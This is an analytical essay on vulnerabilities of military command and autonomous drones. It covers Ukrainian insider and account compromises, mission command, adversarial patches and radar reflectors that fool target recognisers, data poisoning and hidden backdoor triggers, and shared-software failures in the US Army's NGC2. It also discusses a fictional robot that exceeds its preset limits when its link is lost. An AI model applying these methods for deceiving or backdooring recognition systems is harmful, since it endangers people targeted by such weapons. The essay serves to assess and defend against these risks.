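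The three US Army officers credit these strikes with ruining Russian coordination west of the Dnieper and ultimately driving the Russians out. That probably overstates their effect, since Ukraine also damaged the bridges that supplied the same troops. Beagle and colleagues warn against blaming the losses on Russian incompetence. American command posts have the same clusters of tents, antennas, generators and vehicles, and are easy to spot from above.

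An army can split a headquarters into small mobile groups, but its staff then lose some of the bandwidth and face-to-face contact that make a large one effective. Software might ease this trade-off by doing the work of several officers, but so far it has also made the trade-off worse. Beagle and colleagues note that servers and digital tools have made command posts larger, even as they made staffs more productive.

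### Phones, passwords and insiders

An opponent can also get into a command system through the people who use it. In RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, cyber-intelligence researcher Dan Black describes how Russian intelligence moved from sabotaging civilian networks to getting inside soldiers' phones and computers. Because the encryption in messaging apps such as Signal is very hard to break, Russian operators trick soldiers into linking their accounts to a second device, which then receives copies of their messages. If the Russians capture a phone, they can keep reading a unit's group chat until someone removes the phone's owner from it. Black writes that investigators traced a lethal strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 to one soldier's compromised Signal account.

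An enemy can use captured tablets to try to enter the command system itself. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that the Russian military hacking group Sandworm had tried to enter the armed forces' combat data system through tablets taken on the battlefield. The SBU found nearly ten malware samples and said it had blocked the attempt. CISA (2023), the American cybersecurity agency, and its allied counterparts confirmed that Sandworm had used such malware against Ukrainian military Android devices. The attackers may still have stolen data, as Michigan Public (2023) reported that Ukrainian experts complained the government had not been open about what was taken.

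An intruder with stolen credentials looks like a legitimate user. Delta is the Ukrainian system that combines drone video, satellite images and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. In December 2022 attackers used a Defence Ministry employee's hacked email account to send Delta users malware that steals information (The Record, *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*). Russian officers had already built a copy of the Delta website to collect passwords.

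Some insiders help the enemy deliberately. In March 2026 the SBU detained a member of the Unmanned Systems Forces whom it accused of working for Russia and Belarus. According to UNN's *SBU detains 'mole' in Unmanned Systems Forces*, he first passed on the movements and numbers of Ukrainian drones while working as a drone operator. His handlers then told him to transfer to a post operating ground robots, and he collected data on those too. In a second case, one man allegedly endangered more than 100 drone operators. The SBU says the FSB, Russia's security service, recruited him before he joined the army and told him to enlist. He then allegedly gave it his unit's coordinates, and the SBU moved the operators out of the area, according to UNN's *He directed missiles at a unit of more than one hundred AFU*.

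Others may not know whom they are helping. Kravchenko's *SBU exposes military man who was preparing Russian attack on “Sea Baby”* describes a member of a Ukrainian naval drone brigade who told acquaintances about his work. Russian intelligence allegedly used one of these acquaintances to get the locations and routes of naval drones from him. All three cases rest on accusations by the SBU, which has an interest in publicising its successes, and none is a conviction.

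Coercion and fatigue leave less evidence. The Ukrainian manual tells units to limit who knows a command post's location because a prisoner might reveal it, but this doesn't show how often prisoners do. It is also hard to prove that an officer would have made a better decision after a night's sleep. Fatigue is a human weakness that software lacks. Armies guard against it by working in shifts, but a second shift needs beds and meals, which makes the headquarters bigger and easier to find.

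### Who remains when the pilot goes

Automation removes some of these targets. A drone that needs no pilot has no control signal for the enemy to trace, and its launch crew can leave as soon as the drone is airborne. A force that loses fewer trained pilots will also miss less often in the following weeks.

But most of the organisation would remain. In a standard Rubicon detachment, about 310 of the 474 posts belong to drone crews, reconnaissance teams and counter-drone teams. The other 165 or so cover command, communications, ammunition, maintenance, supply and medical evacuation. Some of the drone crews would remain too, because people still have to take the drones forward, arm them and launch them, and those people leave tracks and carry phones.

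The people who make the software work are further back. Rubicon's departments have roughly 270 people, including groups for computer vision, artificial intelligence and software development. An autonomous force needs programmers to write the code, data labellers to mark vehicles in the training images, administrators to decide which users and updates the network accepts, and maintainers to load those updates onto the drones. An officer still sets the mission. If an intruder uses that officer's account to change the search area, the drone may work perfectly and still attack the wrong place.

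These people are usually farther from the front than a pilot, so they are harder to kill, but an opponent can still bribe or deceive them from a distance. Each may also have far wider access than a pilot. A compromised pilot can misuse one drone at a time, whereas a compromised programmer may be able to alter every drone in the fleet.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 pilots each control one drone team, and each pilot has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%, but the force should expect to lose control of only 2 teams. Suppose five administrators with the same 2% risk replace the pilots, and each can reach all 100 teams. The chance of any compromise falls to just under 10%. But one compromise now exposes all 100 teams, so the expected loss rises to nearly 10 teams.

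The smaller group can still be the safer choice. Five people are easier to vet and watch than 100, and cutting each administrator's risk to 0.4% would bring the expected loss back to 2 teams. Limiting each administrator to 20 teams would have the same effect. Delta has some protection of this kind. Illia Vitiuk, then the SBU's head of cybersecurity, said that no individual user could reach all the components of such platforms, according to Michigan Public. Even with the same expected loss, five administrators with full access would leave a small risk of losing every team on the same day, and a commander might reasonably prefer to lose a team or two every year.

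### Mission command when headquarters is cut off

Mission command gave armies a way to survive the loss of headquarters long before they had software. Under this approach, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder developed the idea in the nineteenth-century Prussian army by giving his officers general directives instead of detailed orders. NATO now treats mission command as its overarching command philosophy.

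An order's purpose is the part that helps when communications fail. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross. Her radio fails at nine, and at ten she sees the convoy using a ford downstream. If she knows why the bridge mattered, she can move her company to protect the ford, whereas otherwise she may spend two hours defending a bridge the convoy no longer needs. Knowing the purpose lets her company stay useful even if an enemy destroys her headquarters.

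This is a strong argument that people make command more robust, though it depends on armies practising what they teach. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that networks tempt senior leaders to direct small units themselves. A commander who can see every squad may control its movements instead of coaching its leaders. Beagle and colleagues likewise describe American headquarters that used their networks to micromanage. Subordinates who have spent years waiting for instructions probably won't start using their own judgement when the network fails. Troops who understand the purpose of their mission also still need ammunition, as the brigades near Kostiantynivka found.

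A machine with preset limits would keep holding the bridge until noon. Its designers could add a rule about the convoy, but only if they had thought of the ford. But the machine won't run away or accept a bribe, and a captain who misreads her orders may attack something her commander wanted spared. Fixed limits are therefore most useful when the situation is unlikely to change and the main worry is a wrongful engagement. When plans change after contact is lost, the captain is more likely to do what her commander would have wanted.

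### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to bring machines into mission command. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Command*, responds to "meaningful human control", a phrase many people use for what the law should require of autonomous weapons. They define such control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Constant observation and immediate intervention require a continuous link that carries a lot of data, and an opponent can jam that link. They argue that requiring both therefore gives the opponent more ways to attack.

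The evidence from Ukraine supports much of this. Transmissions reveal crews and command posts, and an enemy who steals an account can use it to send orders as well as reports. But the argument is strongest against continuous remote steering, the most demanding form of human control. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that control can take other forms. For example, a drone could fly without transmitting and listen only for a coded order to stop, which would leave people some ability to intervene without a constant video feed.

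Under "meaningful human command", the commander would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would choose how to carry out the task. It could act alone only within "certified and bounded" limits, meaning that testers had approved its behaviour under stated conditions. Under the proposal, people remain accountable because they decide to build, approve and deploy every such machine, so there is always a chain of human responsibility. That seems right, but an opponent can bribe, deceive or impersonate the people in that chain.

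Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the robot to report any change of route that adds more than 5% to the journey, along with a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when contact returns.

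The story is persuasive because most sergeants would have done the same. But the robot went beyond its preset limit because it lost contact, so an opponent could loosen such a machine's limits by jamming its link. This matters little if an ambulance arrives a few minutes late, but an armed drone might search a wider area than its commander allowed. A safer design would separate preferences, such as journey time, from limits that never loosen, such as the boundary of the search area.

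The story illustrates mission command, but it is also weak evidence that machines can handle it, because Hepworth and colleagues decided how their fictional robot would behave. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker judged that machines could accept risk but could not share mutual trust, and that they could only partly understand a mission, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders or show initiative. Hepworth and colleagues raise all four partial ratings to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and rely heavily on the robot to justify the change.

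Much of the proposal's safety therefore depends on the certificate. Testers can check fairly directly whether a vehicle stays inside a boundary on a map, at least while it can determine its position. Certifying that a machine has understood what the commander wants is much harder. Hepworth and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured, formalised or even defined understanding in machines, and that it may be impossible to predict what such a system will do in every circumstance. Testers would also have to foresee the conditions of a war, and the machine would have to detect when conditions differed from those tested.

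The proposal still needs communication, which Hepworth and colleagues list as one of three main requirements. Their robot sends regular updates along with the casualty's vital signs, and those signals could help an enemy find the robot or the people receiving them. At the end of the story, the robot reviews its mission to improve its own systems. If the review changes how it makes decisions, the old certificate no longer covers it, and someone will have to test it again before its next mission.

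## Deceiving sensors and corrupting trained models

When a drone has no pilot, software has to identify what the camera or radar is pointing at. The software may fail because conditions have changed since its training, or because an opponent has hidden the target or built a fake one. An opponent may also design an adversarial input, such as a printed pattern that makes a particular model err, or tamper with the model's training data.

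### From an image to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. An image recogniser multiplies and adds those numbers in many layers, using millions of stored weights, and produces a raw score for each possible label. During training, a program compares the scores with labels that people supplied and adjusts the weights until the right label usually scores highest.

Radar images go through the same process. Synthetic aperture radar sends pulses from successive points along an aircraft or satellite's path and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night and through smoke, but people find the pictures hard to read.

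A formula called softmax commonly turns the raw scores into percentages. For a recogniser with only three labels:

confidence in "tank" = e^(tank score) / (e^(tank score) + e^(lorry score) + e^(bus score))

Here e is about 2.718. Suppose a real tank gets raw scores of 5 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus. The confidence in "tank" is then 94%. Next the camera points at a combine harvester, which wasn't in the training data. None of the labels is right, but the three percentages still have to add up to 100. If the harvester's tracks and long unloading pipe raise the tank score to 7 and the other scores stay the same, the confidence in "tank" is 99%.

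The harvester gets a higher figure than the tank because the formula only compares the labels with one another and does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training images. Many detectors also produce an "objectness" score for whether anything is there, which helps them ignore empty ground. But they learn that score from the same examples, so it can also be wrong in an unfamiliar scene.

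### Changed conditions

An object detector can fail badly even when no one is trying to deceive it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used overhead pictures of cars to test a detector trained on everyday photographs. Its average precision, a score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections, was zero. A version trained further on photographs taken from aircraft scored 45%.

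Weather can also make detectors much less accurate. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that adding digital rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to aerial pictures of cars reduced its detector's average precision from 56% to 34%.

It is hard to predict which models a change will affect. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested one model that outlines vehicles and another that draws boxes around them. The first model outlined 1,800 of 2,534 simulated vehicles well enough for their test, but did so in only 5 of 24 photographs of die-cast miniatures. The second model found the vehicle in 23 of the same 24 photographs.

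Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to the American advocacy group ARI, its vision software was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine in 2022 because it had learned mainly from American operations in Afghanistan. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. This is an anecdote that ARI took from a podcast, and ARI is not neutral, since it wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. Still, in this case people noticed that the system was failing, and the task gave them time to fix it.

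A recogniser may also have learned the wrong cues in training. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes radar recognisers that rely too heavily on the background rather than on the target's own reflections. Such a model could score well on test images from the same terrain as its training images, then fail when the target moves to different terrain.

### Decoys and camouflage

An army may be able to hide a vehicle from a recognition model without knowing anything about the model. Shrestha and colleagues digitally placed an ordinary cargo marking on simulated vehicles, as a baseline for their specially designed decals. The ordinary marking defeated recognition in 33 to 37% of cases with one model, which finds objects from a written description, but in 1% or fewer with two others. An army that paints its lorries at random might therefore fool one enemy system but not another.

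Woo and Lee found a larger effect when they digitally covered car roofs with a random pattern, which cut average precision from 56% to 20%. Much of this drop may come from covering up the car, and a tarpaulin, which armies already have, might do the same.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) take the same view in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They judged many attacks designed to hide objects from AI infeasible in real operations, because the attacker needs to know too much and has no practical way to deliver them. They pointed to older, proven techniques as alternatives.

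A decoy supplies the features that a recogniser associates with a target, so the force wastes a weapon or, if the decoy is near a house, hits something it should have spared. Metal corner reflectors, for example, make a small object look bright on radar by sending the pulse back strongly towards its source.

### Patterns made for a particular model

An adversarial input takes more work to make. The attacker starts with a copy of the model, or one like it, and has a program adjust a pattern repeatedly until the model's score for the real object drops. The result may be a patch that looks like a colourful poster to a person. Researchers call the attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and "black-box" if not.

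These patches work very well on a computer. The table compares average precision in digital, white-box tests with no patch, a random patch and an optimised patch. The two studies trained and scored their detectors differently, so the figures are only comparable within a row.

| Test | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, patch on the roof | 56% | 20% | 6% |
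| Woo and Lee, strips around the car | 56% | 27% | 7% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, photographs from aircraft | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, photographs from a low drone | 71% | 71% | 2% |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. The roof results don't support this claim well, because a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. The detector's confidence scores support the claim better, falling by an average of 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the optimised one.

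In the low-drone test, the random patch had no effect, so the optimised pattern caused the whole collapse. But average recall fell only from 77% to 73%, so the detector still found nearly as many of the real vehicles, and the patch had mostly created false detections. In a weapon, these could cause wrongful engagements, or missed ones if the weapon targeted a false detection instead of the vehicle.

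#### From the screen to the desert

The patches did much worse once Hartnett and colleagues printed them. In the Californian desert, they fixed sheets 4 feet square to a Jeep or laid them along its route. A drone filmed 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet. The researchers could not find any frame where a patch worked as intended, even with the model they had designed it for.

That is good evidence that these attacks are hard to carry out, but weaker evidence that they are impossible. The researchers designed one set of patches on satellite images at a scale where each would have covered 48 metres of ground, then printed them about 1.2 metres wide, some 40 times smaller. The difference matters because, in one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect entirely. A more careful attacker would match the patch's size to the expected view.

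Woo and Lee report more favourable results for printed patches, which they say were filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's objectness score fell to between 20 and 75% of its usual value. However, in the caption of their results table they credit a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, so this may not be new evidence. A lower score also doesn't always mean a missed vehicle, since a car that normally scores 0.95 would still pass a threshold of 0.5 after losing a quarter of its score.

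Shrestha and colleagues tried to make their simulated attack realistic by using only colours their printer could reproduce. Against four detectors, their best decal succeeded only 2.6 percentage points more often than a comparison decal of the same size. Decals worked better against models that outline vehicles, but the results depended heavily on the camera's height. With the camera nearly overhead, a decal succeeded against one such model in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

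For an attack drone, that range may be too short to matter. At 100 km/h a drone covers 30 metres in about a second, and by then it is already committed to its dive. A reconnaissance drone at several hundred metres would probably see too little of the pattern for it to work.

Shrestha and colleagues also ran a small trial with printed decals. They put the decals on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a flight at 20 to 50 metres. All 21 attempts failed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)^21, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 13.3%. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the trial can't show that printing made the attack less effective. The 21 pairs of photographs also came from only seven poses, and counting each pose as one trial would raise the 13.3% limit to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim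 about full-size vehicles outdoors.

#### Radar reflectors

Attacks on radar recognisers have even less evidence from physical tests. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who places four corner reflectors on and around a target such as a tank. The attacker knew everything about the model but did not know the radar's viewing angle. The arrangement fooled the model 69.1% of the time.

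Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar. They say an opponent might try one because whoever receives the images probably depends on software to read them, so the attacker has less need to make the reflectors inconspicuous.

#### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker who knows exactly what the camera will see can do much better. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate digital patch for each of 24 pictures, and every one worked, while a single printable patch for all vehicles worked in 42% of the same pictures. A real attacker can't tailor patches this way, because that would mean repainting the vehicle for every drone that passes.

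Getting a copy of the model may be easier in war than laboratory research suggests. Weapons crash without exploding, and Ukrainian investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike found an unencrypted computer on a Russian drone. This weakens RAND's argument about knowledge, at least for expendable drones. Its argument about delivery still holds, because having the model doesn't ensure that the pattern stays in view at the right size and angle.

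*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who already has network access. Hartnett and colleagues make the same point about altering images digitally.

### Testing on military vehicles

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to find out how much of this matters on a battlefield. Its programme description, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER is to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, and will work on autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

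The design addresses several objections to the academic tests. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on more than one sensor, and DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the system. Teams may combine physical objects with hacking. AFCEA, a defence technology association, describes four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises.

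Kitware (2026), one of the contractors, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May 2026 that includes field tests, so the most useful results may not come for some time. For now, there is no field evidence that a cheap sticker can blind a military drone, or that military models are safe from such attacks.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An opponent can also corrupt a model before anyone fields it, by adding altered or mislabelled examples to the training set (data poisoning). Crude poisoning makes the model worse in general, and testers may notice. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to catch because the model works normally unless a particular marker appears in the input. The altered training examples all contain that marker, so the model learns to give a label of the attacker's choice whenever the marker is present.

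A small amount of bad data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) defines the poisoning ratio as the number of backdoored examples divided by the number of clean ones, so 100 altered pictures among 10,000 clean ones give a ratio of 1%. A higher ratio strengthens the trigger but makes it easier to find. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), where the attacker could alter the training data, a small number of poisoned samples was enough for the trigger to succeed more than 90% of the time. None of the defences in the study reliably detected the samples or removed the backdoor.

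The trigger for a backdoor can be a physical object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested wearable objects as triggers against face-recognition models. Models without a backdoor were 99 to 100% accurate on pictures without a trigger, and a successful backdoor has to leave that accuracy nearly intact. Some objects worked better than others, and earrings worked poorly.

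Neither experiment used aerial or radar images, and distance and angle would cause the same problems for a marker on a lorry as for a printed patch. But an attacker who corrupts the training has one advantage, because he can choose a large, simple marker and train the model to respond to it, while someone designing a patch has to work with the model's existing weaknesses.

A test on 10,000 ordinary pictures would not reveal such a trigger unless one of them happened to contain the marker. Controlling who can access the data and the model is a better protection. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Labellers and administrators with legitimate access would still be a risk.

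### How people compare

ARI argues for keeping a person involved because people can recognise adversarial attacks that algorithms can't. It takes this claim from a 2022 essay by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military think tank, and cites no test of whether people can do this. The claim is probably right for printed patches, because a person who looks at a Jeep with a colourful square on its roof still sees a Jeep, and may wonder why the square is there.

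The claim is much weaker for radar images, because an analyst who can't read the picture will probably rely on the software's label. Someone looking at a blurred thermal image may have the same difficulty. People also fall for ordinary decoys. After NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, Newsweek reported that a US Air Force team had found 14 destroyed tanks on the ground, while early official claims had put the number at roughly 120. Some of the gap may come from counting the same wreck twice, but Serbian forces had also put out fake tanks and guns.

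In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered everyday pictures to mislead a group of models, then flashed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers chose the wrong label more often than they did with a control version of the same alterations. The pictures had nothing to do with targeting, but the result suggests that some of people's advantage over models depends on having time to look.

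People's larger advantage may be that they can use information from outside the image. An officer can ask why a tank battalion has left no tracks in wet ground, send a second drone or telephone the unit that was there yesterday. A recogniser with three labels can do none of this. Software could cross-check some of the same facts if its designers had included them. But an officer who has only the cropped image and a few seconds can't do much more than the recogniser.

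### Defences and what they cost

Using several types of sensor together makes deception harder. A painted sheet may look like a tank to a colour camera, but it won't give off an engine's heat. Extra sensors add weight, power use and expense, all of which matter on a small drone. Designers must also decide what happens when the sensors disagree.

Suppose two sensors each wrongly accept 2% of non-targets and miss 10% of real targets, with independent errors. If both must agree before an attack, the weapon wrongly attacks 0.04% of non-targets but misses 19% of real targets. If either is enough, it wrongly attacks almost 4% of non-targets but misses only 1% of real targets. Requiring both to agree also lets an opponent block every attack by blinding one sensor, just as a jammer can block every attack that needs approval by radio. The errors may not be independent, because a decoy with a heater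 inside can fool both sensors.

Adversarial training adds examples altered by attacks, with their correct labels, to the training set. *ARMOR* (2026) applies it to aerial detectors with little data. Producing the attacks takes extra computing, and the resulting model often does somewhat worse on ordinary pictures. The model is also best protected against attacks like those in its training. Hartnett and colleagues point out that the defender is generally at a disadvantage, because attackers can move to a newer method.

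Another option is abstention, where the system declines to give a label and holds fire or asks a person. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence is low, but this would miss the combine harvester, which was labelled with 99% confidence. A better rule would be to abstain when an input is far from the training data, but measuring that distance requires a separate check that makes its own errors. Abstention also leads to missed engagements. If a system sets aside 10% of 1,100 objects and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the review takes nearly two hours. An opponent could lengthen it by putting out odd-looking objects.

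Human review catches some of what is left, particularly deceptions that make no sense in context. The reviewer needs a communications link, enough time and a picture that a person can read, but jamming can cut the link and a rush of targets can leave too little time. Review adds little against a good physical decoy unless the reviewer has another source of information. If a drone will fly beyond radio range, the people who choose its search area have to judge the context before launch, for example by keeping it away from farms at harvest time.

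### Weapons that keep learning

Most military recognition systems stop learning before they are fielded. A weapon that continues to learn could adjust to new camouflage or a change of season, but the opponent would then supply part of its training data. Homeland Security Newswire points out that the opponent could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what the system observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts. The article does not claim that any weapon has yet adapted to battlefield data in this way, so the danger remains a prediction.

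New training examples have to be labeled, either by people or by software. Suppose a drone fleet attacks whatever its software labels "tank" with over 90% confidence, then adds those pictures to its training data as confirmed tanks. The opponent puts out tractors with wooden gun barrels, and a few score 91%. The drones hit them, the software stores them as tanks, and the next version gives tractors a higher score. After several rounds, the drones may attack tractors that have no fake barrels. A crew who looked at the wreckage could correct the labels, but if the drone has no video link, they often have no images to check.

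A weapon's original certificate also stops applying after each update, so Homeland Security Newswire recommends continuous monitoring and a reliable way to deactivate or reassess a weapon whose behaviour changes. Both are difficult when the weapon has lost contact.

A safer arrangement is to let drones collect pictures but keep their models fixed. People at a base would check the labels, retrain the model, test it and send out the new version. This takes time, during which the opponent's latest disguise keeps working, and it gives the opponent a reason to deceive the labelling staff. A force could shorten the delay by letting drones update less dangerous parts themselves, such as their estimate of the wind, while only people can change what counts as a target.

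## Shared software and networks: one flaw in every unit

When a base sends one tested model to every drone in a fleet, every drone also gets that model's mistakes. A disguise that fools one drone will probably fool the rest, so a commander with ten drones can't count on nine of them as backups. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one shared flaw makes many units fail at once.

### What ten identical drones are worth

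Suppose each of N drones has a probability p of failing by itself, and a flaw that they all share has a probability q of showing up on a mission. If the flaw shows up, all of them fail. If it doesn't, which has a probability of 1 − q, they all fail only if each one happens to fail separately. So:

probability that all N fail = q + (1 − q)pᴺ

Take p as 10% and q as 1%:

| Drones | Chance that all fail, no shared flaw | Chance that all fail, with the shared flaw |
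|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 9 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100 |

Once there are three drones, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. Halving q would then reduce the risk more than adding any number of drones.

A trial that reports only the average number of failures would hardly show the effect of the shared flaw. Out of ten drones, the expected number of failures is 1 without the flaw and 1.09 with it.

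A fixed q of 1% also describes a random bug better than a flaw an enemy can exploit, because the enemy will save it for the mission that matters most. For that mission, q is close to 100%. Extra drones are wasted if the flaw makes them ignore a disguised launcher, and if it makes them mistake tractors for tanks, each extra drone can hit another tractor.

### Whether crews fail separately

Ten human crews also share a good deal, such as a manual, recognition charts and perhaps instructors. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people working separately make different mistakes. They had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

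Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the formula behind this result, which applies to any two checkers:

probability that both err = (first's average error rate × second's average error rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the same cases are hard for both. Suppose two crews each misidentify 1% of the easier half of objects and 19% of the harder half, or 10% overall. Both will misidentify the same object 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. With ten such crews, the chance that all of them misidentify a given object is about 1 in 33 million. That is about 300 times higher than if their errors were independent, but far lower than the 1 in 100 for the identical drones.

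Crews lose this advantage when the doctrine is wrong. If the recognition chart labels an ally's vehicle as hostile, every crew that follows the chart will misidentify that vehicle. They also lose the advantage when they all review proposals from the same software because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads the software's assessment first is no longer an independent check.

Nobody seems to have measured q for either crews or drones in combat, so any estimate of the human advantage is a guess. I expect crews to fail more often on an average day but to have fewer days on which they all fail. Crews can also correct a shared error quickly, because the first one to hit a wooden tank can radio the others, while a drone fleet has to wait for a new model.

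### Mixing different systems

A force could instead give half its drones different software. If each half of a ten-drone fleet has a 1% chance of being disabled by a software flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance of losing all ten falls to about 1 in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least five roughly doubles, to 2%. Splitting the software therefore helps a force that can still do its job with five drones, but hurts one that needs eight.

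Two systems also cost more to test, repair and update, and they give an opponent more code to search for flaws. A second supplier may not add much variety. Ghanem warns that two independent companies may license the same AI model or train on the same public data. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors. A buyer should therefore test both systems on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together.

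### The US Army's common platform

The US Army is putting shared software at the centre of command. Its Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), describes its four layers. Radios and satellites carry the data, computers store it, a common data layer supplies it to every application, and the applications show it to soldiers.

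This can save a lot of time, since a scout's report can reach a gun crew without anyone retyping it. Anduril, the defence company that led the first prototype, said crews using the prototype in a live-fire exercise fired in seconds, while crews on the old system struggled with delays. The company also advertised that the prototype was working eight weeks after it won the contract.

#### The memorandum of 5 September 2025

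Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, was much less impressed. In an internal memorandum, Chiulli criticised how the prototype handled access, logging and outside software. Reuters obtained the memorandum, and BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. One stolen password might therefore expose the whole system. The prototype also kept no log of what users did, so investigators could not have traced what an intruder had read or changed.

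The NGC2 platform hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli wrote that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli also criticised a rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight".

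Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development and that the report was "an outdated snapshot". Palantir, which supplied another part of the platform, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own product. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities.

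None of these replies contradicts the memorandum. Anduril and Garciga claimed that the problems were fixed or being dealt with, which implies that they had been real. Palantir's reply leaves out the other companies' applications, where Chiulli had counted the flaws. Developers can switch on logging within weeks, but it takes longer to work out who should see what across a division and to check more than 600 possible vulnerabilities. As reported, the replies included no test results. By December Congress was considering holding back half the programme's money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

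#### What had changed by mid-2026

By July 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and officials described a much stricter process. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. The Army has excluded vendors that couldn't meet its requirements, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences during trials. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

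These steps answer the criticism of outside software fairly well. The quarantine also suggests that the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the platform. There is less public evidence on who can open what. Soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so the vendors let them log in once, with further security checks in the background. This is sensible, but if those checks fail, a captured tablet becomes more useful to the enemy.

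There is little public test evidence. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division ran the system on over 160 field computers and 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). Neither that article nor the U.S. Army announcement gives the number of attacks that got through. GAO notes that after an exercise early in the year, the Army's testers deferred a review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

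During a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July, heat caused a common-cause failure without any action by an opponent. It affected all the equipment at once, and some of it overheated. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers found they could keep an antenna working by cooling it with a T-shirt soaked in iced water. Some soldiers also lost their connection for a time, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. A whiteboard is a slow backup, but it shares no software with the tablets.

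#### From two systems to one

Until June 2026, the Army used different prototypes in two divisions, Anduril's in the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's in the 25th. It then chose Anduril's software, Lattice, as the basis of a common data layer for both. Anduril hoped to finish moving the 25th onto it by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

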